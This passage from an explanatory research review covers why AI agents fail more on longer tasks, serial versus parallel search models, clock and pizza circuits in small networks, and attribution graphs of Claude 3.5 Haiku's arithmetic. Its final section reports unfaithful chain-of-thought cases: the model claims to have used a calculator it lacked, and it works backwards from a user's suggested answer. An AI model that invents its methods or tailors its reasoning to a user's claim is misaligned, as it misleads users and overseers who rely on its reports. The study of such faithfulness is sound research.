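| 4, gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points (26.0 to 36.7) |

In the first experiment, Qwen got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs and 573 of 800 long ones. The short version did better on 65 chains and the long version on 17, with 18 ties.

A longer chain puts longer lists in the prompt and requires the model to write more values. Zhao separated these two effects by giving Qwen the lists for 48 steps but asking for only the first 24 values. In the third experiment, the longer lists accounted for a drop of 11.5 points, and asking for more values accounted for 1.3 points, too few to distinguish from zero. The total drop was only 9.5 points because an added instruction seems to have helped slightly. The longer lists added just 144 tokens to the prompt. With gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the drop,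 and asking for more values also had a clear effect.

These results don't explain why longer lists caused errors. Qwen may have had trouble finding the right entry, or its longer chain of thought may have introduced the mistakes. When Zhao gave Qwen steps 25 to 48 as a new task, with the correct starting value, its error rate returned to the level of a short task.

The failure rate also rose within at least some of the long chains, though not necessarily most of them. If the second half of a chain were no harder than the first, the chance of completing all 48 steps would be at least the square of the chance of completing the first 24. In the first experiment, the actual chance was about 50 percentage points lower than that on average. This comparison uses only runs of the same length, so it doesn't depend on the prefix assumption.

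Methods that used only the final results exaggerated this rise. In the second experiment, with the recommended settings, one such method gave an estimate of 7.5 for k, but 4.2 when applied to checkpoints within the long runs. Zhao tested only two models on one artificial task without tools. The results show that the assumption can fail, but not how often it fails in an agent's ordinary work.

### METR's data reanalysed

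Zhao then applied the repeated-run method to two sets of METR's results, one with 170 tasks and a later one with 228. The sets share 155 tasks, so the second is not an independent check of the first. When METR (2026) introduced the larger set, it noted that changing the tasks had slightly changed the quantity it was estimating.

The method estimates 1/k, which is above 1 for a falling rate and below 1 for a rising one. Zhao repeated the analysis for many models and many selections of tasks. None of the more than 600 estimates had a 95% interval entirely above 1, so Zhao found no sign of the decline Ord had inferred.

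However, in the earlier data, all five models with horizons of at least 100 minutes had intervals entirely below 1, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches to reduce the risk of shared faults. For GPT-5, the estimate was 0.30 (interval 0.12 to 0.54), which corresponds to a k of about 3.3. In the later data, only five such models had enough runs for this comparison, and three of them had intervals entirely below 1. The result also depended on how METR had timed the tasks. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but kept only tasks that people had completed while being timed, none of the ten models in the later data had an interval entirely below 1.

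All these estimates assume that long tasks are no harder at the start than short ones. Suppose the hazard rate is constant within each task, but a task twice as long has twice the rate from its first minute. The total hazard then grows with the square of the length, and the method gives k = 2. It would give the same result if the rate rose within each task and length had no other effect. METR's data can't distinguish these two explanations, and Zhao's experiments showed a bias in this direction.

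Measuring task length in human time causes another problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) used METR's 228 tasks and results from 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Because difficulty hardly changes between two and 30 minutes, the failure rate per human minute would also seem to fall, whatever happened within the tasks.

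### Studies that vary the length

Repetitive tasks avoid some of these problems because every step is the same operation. On letter shifting and similar tasks, Hou and colleagues found that accuracy fell more steeply with length than it would if each step had the same chance of error. Differences in difficulty can't explain this, because pooling problems with different constant error rates always makes the combined error rate fall over successive steps. The error rate must have risen in some way as the task grew.

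Their results don't show how it rose. Four formulas fitted the curves about equally well and gave similar values for the length at which accuracy collapsed, which ranged from 7 to 344 items depending on the model and task. Even the longest of these is far below the amount of text the models can handle, so Hou and colleagues ruled out that limit as the main cause. Later steps may have been harder than earlier ones, or every step may have been harder in a long string. Each prompt also contained ten problems, so lengthening the strings made the whole prompt much longer, and longer prompts caused errors in Zhao's experiments.

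Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, studied tasks closer to real work. They analysed 23,392 attempts by ten open models at 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They reported that as tasks get longer, reliability falls faster than compounding errors would predict. They treated medium tasks as twice as long as short ones and long tasks as four times as long. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. If errors simply compounded, it would complete 33% of long ones, but it completed 22%.

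The claim doesn't hold for the ten models together. Applying the same calculation to each model and averaging the results, with one more doubling for the longest tasks, gives the last column of this table:

| Human time | Average success | Prediction from compounding |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | (starting point) |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 62% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% | 46% |
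| Over 120 minutes | 52.1% | 29% |

Success on the longest tasks was far higher than compounding predicts. The gap would be larger if the calculation used human time, which grows much more than twofold from one group to the next.

The type of work mattered more than its length. On software tasks, models completed an average of 90% of the work for the shortest tasks and 44% for the longest. On document tasks, the average fell only from 74% to 71%. Khanal and colleagues noted that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. So even if agents failed at a constant rate per action, their failure rate per hour of human work would vary with the type of work.

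One result is weak evidence about the prefix assumption. GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first subtask in 1% of attempts at short tasks and 25% of attempts at the longest ones. Khanal and colleagues attributed such early failures to agents persisting with their mistakes, but longer tasks may also begin with harder subtasks. The short and long tasks were different tasks, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

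### Controls for three causes of failure

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, a position paper from Tencent, distinguish three reasons why agents might fail more on longer tasks, and give a control for each:

| Cause | What changes in a longer task | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding errors | More stages have to succeed, but none is harder | Test each stage separately and multiply the success rates |
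| Harder stages | The task contains more difficult or ambiguous work | Compare tasks whose stages are equally difficult |
| Effects of history | Earlier text, errors or changes make later work harder | Compare runs that keep their history with runs that reset, shorten or repair it |

An agent might have to make four repairs and succeed at each one 80% of the time when tested separately. If compounding were the only problem, it would complete all four about 41% of the time. If it completes them only 10% of the time, something else must be wrong, but the gap doesn't show what. The prediction also depends on how researchers divide the task into stages and what information they give the agent at the start of each one.

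Peng and colleagues applied the third control to real software with ChainSWE, a benchmark of 304 bugs arranged in 100 sequences. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. In the standard setting, 318 of 663 failures on later bugs involved bugs that the same system could fix from correct code. Since the bugs were the same, the difference can't come from later bugs being harder. The agents' earlier changes made the later work harder, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of faulty code from other effects of those changes.

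An agent can also become less accurate when its history contains its own mistakes. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, who had models keep track of a running value and altered their earlier answers. Models were less accurate when the history contained more errors, even with the number of turns and the format held fixed, so the length of the history can't explain the result.

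Without such a control, the cause can remain unclear even when the difference is large. In a benchmark of long software projects, some agents shortened their history partway through an attempt to save space. None of the 71 attempts in which this happened succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. Shortening the history may have removed information the agents needed, or agents may have done it mostly in attempts that were already going badly.

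## Systems with the same accuracy and different computations

Zhao proved that one success curve can fit several patterns of failure within a task. Psychologists faced a similar problem decades earlier, when they used response times to work out how people search their memory. That case can be proved in a few lines. Researchers have also looked inside small neural networks that score the same to see how their computations differ.

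### Searching a memorised list

In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, Sternberg (1966) showed students one to six digits to memorise, then a test digit. They pulled one lever if the test digit was on the list and another if it wasn't. They chose the wrong lever on only 1.3% of trials, so the useful measure was response time. Each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to the average response time, and a straight line accounted for 99.4% of the variation in the averages.

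Sternberg inferred that people do a serial search, comparing the test digit with the memorised digits one at a time, at about 38 milliseconds each. He also inferred that they go through the whole list even after finding a match, because the lines for "yes" and "no" answers were about equally steep for lists of two or more digits. If people stopped at the match, they would check only about half the list on average before answering "yes", so the "yes" line would be half as steep as the "no" line.

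In a parallel search, all the comparisons start at once and the person answers when the slowest one finishes. Longer lists still take longer, because the slowest of six comparisons usually takes longer than the slowest of two, but each extra digit adds less time than the one before. If comparison times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 38 milliseconds, the slowest of six takes about 93 milliseconds on average, compared with 228 for six comparisons in a row. Sternberg acknowledged that a straight line alone could not rule out parallel search. He calculated the fastest that response times could rise with list length in a parallel search with independent comparison times, and the students' times rose faster than that.

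### A parallel search with the same times

Sternberg's calculation left out parallel searches in which the comparisons share a limited capacity and slow each other down. Several researchers noticed this within a few years, as Townsend (1990) describes in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*. Townsend's work in the early 1970s showed that serial and parallel models could each reproduce the other's response times.

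Two digits are enough for the proof. Suppose a comparison that has the system's full capacity finishes at a constant rate v, however long it has been running.

- In the serial search, one comparison runs and finishes at rate v. The other then starts and also finishes at rate v.
- In the parallel search, both comparisons start together with half the capacity each, so each finishes at rate v/2. The rate at which one or the other finishes is v/2 + v/2 = v. The remaining comparison then gets all the capacity and finishes at rate v. The time it has already spent running makes no difference, because the rate is constant.

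In both searches, therefore, the first comparison to finish does so at rate v, and so does the second. The total time averages 2/v in both, and its full distribution is identical. With n digits, each parallel comparison initially runs at rate v/n, the next finish always comes at rate v, and the total time averages n/v. If v is about 26 per second, both searches produce Sternberg's 38 milliseconds per digit.

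A rising straight line is therefore evidence that capacity is limited, but not that people make the comparisons one at a time. A flat line would be more informative, because a serial search could keep response times constant as the list grew only by speeding up each comparison in exact proportion to the number of digits, which is hard to believe. Townsend notes that accuracy is ambiguous too, since typical scores in experiments where people report everything they saw in a brief display fit either kind of model.

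Some researchers defended the serial interpretation on the grounds that it was simpler. Townsend replied that simplicity is hard to measure, and that people soon accept a convention as fact if nobody contests it.

### Slowing one comparison at a time

To distinguish the two kinds of search, Townsend recommended experiments that slow each comparison separately. An experimenter might do this by making one memorised item easy to confuse with the test item. Suppose a comparison always takes 100 milliseconds, or 150 when slowed, and that parallel comparisons don't share capacity:

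| Comparisons slowed | Serial search | Parallel search |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 200 ms | 100 ms |
| One | 250 ms | 150 ms |
| Both | 300 ms | 150 ms |

Slowing a second comparison adds another 50 milliseconds to the serial search but nothing to the parallel search, where the person is already waiting for the other slow comparison. Real comparison times vary, so the second delay would add some time to a real parallel search, but less than it would on its own. Townsend reports a proof that this holds for every parallel search in which the comparisons are independent and all have to finish.

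The method assumes that slowing one comparison doesn't affect the other. This isn't true of the shared-capacity search in the proof above, where a slow comparison keeps using capacity that the other could have had. The delays in that search add up exactly as they do in a serial search, because a fixed capacity needs the same time for the same total work, whether it handles the items in turn or together. So a combined delay smaller than the sum of the separate delays is evidence of parallel search, but a combined delay equal to that sum doesn't prove that the search is serial.

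When psychologists later used this method on two-item lists, some people showed the parallel pattern and others showed the serial one, in which the delays added up. Some switched between the two when the pause before the test item changed. The delays added up in the group average, so the average alone would have looked serial. A 2011 review by Townsend, Yang and Burns, *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, still called serial and parallel models "shockingly hard to tell apart".

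### Two ways to add on a clock face

Researchers can record every number in a small neural network, but they can't record every step of a person's memory search. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Their networks used the numbers 0 to 58, but the procedures are easier to follow with 0 to 11, where 10 + 6 = 4.

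Many of the networks learned to represent the numbers as points on a circle. With twelve numbers, 1 would be at 30°, 2 at 60° and so on. Zhong and colleagues found two procedures that start from this circle.

The clock procedure adds the angles. For 1 + 3, it adds 30° and 90° to get 120°, which is the position of 4. For 10 + 6, it adds 300° and 180° to get 480°, which is one full turn plus 120° and so also gives 4. A network stores each point as a pair of coordinates, not as an angle, so it has to use identities such as

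cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

This means multiplying a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. The network can multiply them with attention, the mechanism that sets how much it uses each part of the input.

The pizza procedure finds the point halfway between the two numbers. For 1 and 3, this midpoint lies in the direction of 2, and for 10 and 6, in the direction of 8. Since 2 and 8 are opposite each other, both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, as does the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 4. Each of the twelve possible answers has its own line, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is closest to. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

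The network doubles the midpoint's angle to get from the line to the answer. Doubling 60° gives 120°, and doubling 240° gives 480°, which is the same direction, so both midpoints lead to 4. In Zhong and colleagues' simplified version, the network does this with the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. It doesn't have to multiply one input by the other, and its ordinary layers can easily compute the absolute values.

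The pizza procedure has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint doesn't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still have midpoints close to the centre. The networks reduced this problem by arranging the numbers around several circles in different orders, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle was closer together on another.

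### How to tell a clock from a pizza

The networks give every possible answer a score and choose the answer with the highest one. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the scores from a single circle of twelve numbers are:

clock: cos(30° × (a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(15° × (a − b))| × cos(30° × (a + b − c))

Both scores are highest when c is the correct sum, except that the pizza score is zero for every answer when the inputs are opposite. The extra factor in the pizza formula makes the score of the correct answer depend on how far apart the inputs are. Each of these sums equals 4:

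| Sum | Difference between the inputs | Clock score for 4 | Pizza score for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 + 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0 + 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 11 + 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Zhong and colleagues used this to compare two networks with perfect accuracy, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention gave both inputs a fixed, equal weight. They measured how much the correct answer's score varied among input pairs with the same difference, and divided this by how much it varied among all pairs. A result near zero means that the difference between the inputs explains most of the variation, as in the pizza procedure. The result was 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.

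They also calculated how a small change to each input's representation would affect the scores. The pizza procedure uses only the midpoint, so the same change to either input should have the same effect. In the clock procedure, the effect of changing one input depends on the value of the other. The effects of changing the two inputs were 99% similar in the fixed-attention network and 33% similar in the ordinary one.

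In the third test, Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the fixed-attention network, and its accuracy fell to zero for pairs with certain differences. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. All three tests therefore indicated that the fixed-attention network used the pizza procedure and the ordinary network used the clock procedure.

The pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores when only one circle remained. The clock formula explained 75%, even though the network was not using the clock procedure. A researcher who had considered only the clock might have taken that fit as reasonable evidence that the network used it.

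Both networks had a circle, so finding it would not have distinguished them either. Similarly, Llama 3.1 8B represents months around a circle but adds them as ordinary numbers.

When Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with gradually stronger attention, the procedure switched from pizza to clock, with signs that some networks in between combined the two. Other networks may use neither procedure. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers did not analyse in detail.

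### Networks trained the same way

Networks can end up with different internal structures even when they have the same design. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry information forward in internal units. Each network had six units and read six binary digits. After each digit, it had to report whether it had seen an odd or even number of 1s so far. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

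To find the units that carried this information, He and colleagues ran a network on two different sequences and copied the activations of some units from one run into the other. If those units carried the odd-or-even information, the network would continue as if it had been given the other sequence. For each network, they looked for the smallest set of units that made this happen more than 90% of the time. The set contained two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

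They did the same with attention heads in Pythia-160m, a small language model that its developers trained ten times with different random seeds. In one task, Mary and John go to a shop, John gives someone a drink, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. They replaced the output of selected heads at the last word with those heads' output from a sentence in which Mary gives the drink. If the model then preferred "John", those heads carried the answer.

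The ten versions of the model were 91% to 99% accurate. Two of them needed only one head to carry the answer, four needed two, and three needed three. For the last, the smallest set the researchers found had five. The best single head carried the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one version and on 23.6% in another.

The heads that carried the answer also changed during training. In the run the researchers followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end. Over the same period, the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the size of the smallest set changed twelve times.

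The number of heads can exaggerate such changes, because a head that slips from 91% to 89% no longer passes the 90% threshold by itself, so many of the twelve changes may have been small. But the fall from 93% to 29% is too large to be an effect of the threshold.

Similar differences appear in larger models. He et al. tested three Qwen2.5 models that named countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. The model with 1.5 billion parameters needed two attention heads to carry the answer, while those with 0.5 billion and 3 billion each needed three.

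### When more trials cannot help

He and colleagues also worked out when an experiment can establish a claim about a system's internal mechanism, and how many trials it needs. Their measure is the information distance from the actual mechanism to the nearest rival for which the claim is false:

D* = max over w of [ min over rivals of Σ wₐ × KL(Pₐ ‖ P′ₐ) ]

Here a is one of the available experiments, and wₐ is the share of trials spent on it. Pₐ gives the probability of each result under the actual mechanism, and P′ₐ gives it under the rival. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the two sets of probabilities are. It is the average of ln(probability under the actual mechanism ÷ probability under the rival) over the results that the actual mechanism produces. The same ratio appears in Bayes' rule, so KL measures how much one trial shifts the odds on average.

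The formula uses the rival that is hardest to distinguish from the actual mechanism, and the mix of experiments that best distinguishes the two. If a researcher accepts a risk α of asserting a false claim, a test that always confirms a true claim needs at least log(1/α) ÷ D* trials on average. For α = 5%, that is about 3 ÷ D* trials.

Suppose there is only one experiment and one rival, and the actual mechanism gives the result "yes" 90% of the time:

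| Chance of "yes" under the rival | Information distance | Minimum average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 | 8 |
| 80% | 0.037 | 82 |
| 90% | 0 | No number is enough |

In the last row, each result is exactly as likely under the rival as under the actual mechanism, so no result changes the odds between them. Any test will therefore accept the claim equally often whether it is true or false. If the researcher limits the risk of accepting a false claim to 5%, the test will accept a true one at most 5% of the time, even after a million trials.

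He and colleagues constructed two such systems. In one, four noisy units feed signals back to each other. In the other, signals pass along a chain in one direction only. For any input, the chance of each output after two updates is exactly the same in both systems, so no experiment that only sets the input and reads the output at that point can distinguish them. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct system after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives those odds after about four trials. The two systems match only at that delay, so other measurements can tell them apart.

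The distance between two systems therefore depends on what researchers can measure. It is zero for the serial search and shared-capacity models of Sternberg's task if researchers can measure only response times. With 59 numbers, there are 3,481 possible pairs to add. If a clock network and a pizza network add every pair correctly, researchers can distinguish them only by looking beyond their answers, for example at the scores they give each possible answer. In the cipher study, counting and the letter table predict slightly different accuracies, so researchers could tell them apart by testing thousands of words.

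### Which questions a system gets wrong

Two systems that each get 80% of questions right may miss the same questions or entirely different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used this to compare people with image-recognition networks. They called their measure error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two systems agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. If their errors are independent, systems with accuracies p and q agree on a fraction pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of questions. For two systems with 80% accuracy, this chance agreement is 68%. The statistic κ is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the two systems agree on 84% of questions, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A κ of zero means they agree no more often than chance predicts.

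The measure is undefined when neither system makes errors, so Geirhos and colleagues used images that were hard to recognise, including silhouettes, line drawings, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. They compared ten people with sixteen networks. The networks tended to miss the same images as each other, even more than people did. But on the line drawings and the images with conflicting textures, people's errors overlapped with the networks' errors little more than chance would predict.

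The researchers concluded that people and networks probably use very different strategies. They treat similar errors as necessary for two systems to share a strategy, but not as sufficient, because different procedures can give the same answers.

Two systems can also use the same process and make different errors. A reasoner whose errors vary randomly from run to run has an error consistency of zero with itself. Low consistency between two systems is therefore evidence of different processes only if each system's errors are repeatable. The comparison between people and networks meets this condition reasonably well, since different people often missed the same images.

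New or harder inputs can also help when accuracy is too high to reveal a difference. A damaged or partly trained pizza network should do worst on numbers that are nearly opposite, but there is no reason to expect this of a clock network. Language models can be given an unlimited variety of inputs, so researchers can nearly always look for questions on which two proposed processes would give different answers.

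### Different heads, same procedure

The Pythia results show that different components can produce the same accuracy, but they don't show that the procedures differ. One attention head in one version of the model might do work that three heads share in another, just as column addition is the same procedure whether one clerk adds all three columns or three clerks take one each.

The experiments also covered only the heads acting at the last word of the sentence, so they don't show how the model identified which name appeared twice. Two versions could handle that earlier step in the same way or differently, whether or not they need the same number of heads. The evidence of different procedures is stronger for clock and pizza, because Zhong and colleagues tested predictions that follow from the operations themselves.

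"Pizza" describes a family of procedures. Any procedure that starts by adding the matching coordinates of the two points will produce scores that depend on the difference between the inputs. The networks used more complicated calculations than the simplified version with absolute values. Zhong and colleagues therefore defined the pizza procedure by its pattern of scores, which a network could produce in several ways.

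Several internal explanations can pass the same test. In some versions of one recurrent network, He and colleagues found two or three different sets of units that each carried the odd-or-even information more than 90% of the time. A researcher who stopped at the first successful set could report any of them as the circuit. He and colleagues also cite two 2025 papers with broader warnings. Méloux and colleagues questioned whether a network's internal explanation is identifiable at all, and Sutter and colleagues examined whether a common way of matching algorithms to networks accepts too many algorithms.

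Small samples make these claims less reliable. He et al. tested claims that a set of attention heads of a given size could carry the answer in GPT-2 family models. They chose cases where the claim was false because the best set fell half a percentage point short of the required success rate. An estimate based on 100 prompts wrongly accepted the claims 38% of the time, and one based on 2,000 prompts did so 16% of the time. A stricter test, which kept collecting trials until the evidence passed a set limit, accepted none of them in 3,600 attempts.

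Researchers who measure only part of a network may be unable to determine its mechanism, however many trials they run. In one set of five-unit networks, He and colleagues recorded three units and left two hidden. The recordings depended only on the product of two numbers that described how reliably the hidden units worked. Values of 0.8 and 0.4 would produce the same recordings as 0.64 and 0.5, since both pairs multiply to 0.32. Setting one of the hidden units directly, even once, made the recordings differ.

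## Addition: the method a model reports and the method traced inside it

Unlike the clock and pizza networks, which could only add, a language model can also describe in words how it added two numbers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares the method described with the method used in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model from October 2024. The model correctly gave 95 as the sum of 36 and 59, but the method it described afterwards differed from the one the researchers had traced inside it.

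### How an attribution graph works

Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. To get around this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025, *Circuit Tracing*) trained a second network, the replacement model, to imitate the original's layers of neurons using a much larger set of units called features. The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6, and the researchers label them by looking at the texts that activate them.

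An attribution graph maps how the replacement model arrives at one token. It contains the features active on the prompt, with arrows showing how much each one raises or lowers the activity of later features. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers keep only those that matter most to the answer and group similar features by hand.

When the researchers ran a replacement model in place of an 18-layer research model, the two models chose the same next token on only about half of the test prompts. So for each prompt they trace, the researchers add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly. Nobody can interpret these terms, and two networks with matching outputs may still work differently. The researchers also copy the original model's attention patterns, so a graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved.

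A graph is therefore a hypothesis, which the researchers test by changing features in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter.

### Two paths to 95

In the graph for 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer and another works out its last digit:

- On the rough path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
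- On the exact path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates one for sums ending in 5.

Together, the rough estimate and the last digit determine the answer, because 95 is the only number ending in 5 that is close to 92. The next closest, 85, is seven away. The model doesn't need to carry a 1, because the rough estimate is already based on both full numbers.

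The feature for the pair of endings works like an entry in a memorised table of single-digit sums. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs this step. A feature adds up a contribution from each input and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a single feature detected sums of 5 directly, so that it was active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Those two pairs use the same four inputs as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so their combined contributions are equal. At least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must then pass the threshold too, although their sums are 4 and 6. The network therefore has to recognise particular pairs before it can recognise their sum.

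Interventions in the original model supported the two-path account. When the researchers suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 expected from 6 + 6, so the exact digits should be interpreted cautiously. Suppressing the rough features did not affect the last-digit path.

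The model uses the same table entry, for numbers ending in 6 and 9, in other contexts, so it had not simply memorised this sum. In one citation, it had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for endings 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

### The explanation the model gave

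The researchers asked for the sum in one word and then asked how the model had got it. The model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers traced how the model computed the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the change of prompt doesn't explain the mismatch between the reported method and the traced one.

The explanation is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9. The graph contains no carrying step, but that absence is weaker evidence than the interventions on the two paths, because the tracing can miss parts of the computation.

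The model's explanation is almost no evidence of how it added. Carrying is the method that textbooks and websites describe, so a model trained on them would probably report it whether or not it had carried. Even if the model had carried, its explanation would not have shown that it could observe itself doing so. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that shaped its internal circuits.

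The example also can't show that written reasoning is misleading when a model uses it to reach an answer, because here the model answered first and explained afterward. If it had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" before answering, it could have followed the carrying method from line to line while still using its internal table for each small sum.

### Rules or rotations

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes the internal method differently. It concludes that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models use a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that each make some answers a little more likely. When Llama 3 8B computes 226 − 68, for example, one neuron makes results between 150 and 180 more likely, and others respond to properties such as whether the first number is even.

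About 200 neurons per layer were enough to reproduce most of Llama's arithmetic, and the researchers could match 91% of the most important ones to a rule. On problems where a given rule applied, disabling all of its neurons cut accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, with other rules still supporting the right answer. The model's errors were not usually due to a missing rule. In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons favoured the right answer slightly less strongly.

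Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, instead found a version of the clock procedure. GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent each number by its position on a line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Together, the line and circles form a kind of helix. All numbers ending in 5 share a point on the circle of 10, while the circle of 100 gives a number's approximate size.

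Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix formula by replacing a number's activations with those the formula predicts. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the correct answer by up to 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activations and 3.1 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. Layers 14 to 18 then combine the helices of the two numbers into one for their sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the layers combine the helices. They suspect that the model multiplies coordinates, as a clock network does, but other methods are possible, since pizza networks get from two circles to a third differently.

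Both studies analysed GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference in models does not explain why their accounts differ. Much of the difference is in the level of description. For example, a neuron that is active when the sum ends in 5 follows a narrow rule, and it also reads one position on the circle of ten. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that resemble those in both accounts, and they regard the rough and exact paths they traced as essentially low- and high-precision versions of the clock. Some features, such as one for sums that begin with 9, do not fit the circles.

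The accounts still disagree about whether the model forms a single representation of the sum before it answers. Nikankin and colleagues describe separate rules whose effects add up, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark describe middle layers that build the sum and later layers that read it. At some layers of GPT-J, inserting the nine-term helix for the sum restored the correct answer better than inserting a 27-number summary of the real activations. This favours a shared representation, though narrow rules could be building it. The effect was weaker in Llama, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the clock may be one of several methods working together.

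### What the errors could have shown

GPT-J correctly answered 80.5% of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. All three did worse on larger numbers, which fits every account of how they add, because sums above 99 need an extra carry and larger numbers are probably rarer in training text.

The types of error would be more informative. In a simplified clock that weights all four circles equally, the score of a possible answer c is the sum of cos(360° × (a + b − c) ÷ T), where T is 2, 5, 10 and 100 in turn. For 36 + 59, this gives:

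| Possible answer | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

The strongest competing answers are off by ten, so their last digit is right. Claude's two paths would produce the same kind of mistake if the rough estimate were off, and so would a set of rules about ranges and last digits. These errors would therefore do little to distinguish the three accounts.

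They could be evidence against carrying, though. Someone who forgets to carry will also answer 85, but 36 + 43 requires no carry, so answers of 69 would be hard to explain as carrying errors, while a rough estimate could easily be too low.

Testing a model on new kinds of problems can also expose a shortcut, without any internal measurements. Pan and colleagues cite a 2025 study of arithmetic done without written steps, in which models treated operations as if their order didn't matter. The models' performance collapsed when the researchers shuffled the premises.

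This evidence does not show how the newest models add. Both rival studies used models that represent a number such as 226 as one token. A model that receives each digit as a separate token has to combine the digits and may use a different method.

### Reasoning that was followed, invented or worked backwards

Explanations a model gives after an answer differ from the steps it writes before answering. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* recommends thinking of a chain of thought less as a story about the model's reasoning and more as a scratchpad that helps with memory and planning. Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples of written steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They counted a step as faithful if the graph showed the model doing the calculation it had written.

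In the first example, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it computing the square root of 64. In the second, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, though the researchers could not rule out that their method had missed one.

In the third example, the user claimed to have solved the whole problem by hand and got 4. The model would next multiply the cosine by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 internally and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. If the angle is in radians, the true value is about 0.755, so a reader checking the figure would have found it roughly right. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8.

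Lindsey and colleagues also changed the suggested answer. In the cosine problem, the model's reasoning always arrived at the new suggestion, while in the square-root problem it always found the correct root. This check needs no access to the model's internals, and its results agreed with the graphs. The graphs also showed how the suggestion entered the calculation, but not why the model used it at all, since that depends on attention. The researchers had a clear guess about each example before they traced it, and finding unfaithful reasoning without such a guess would be harder.

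### Checking many chains of thought

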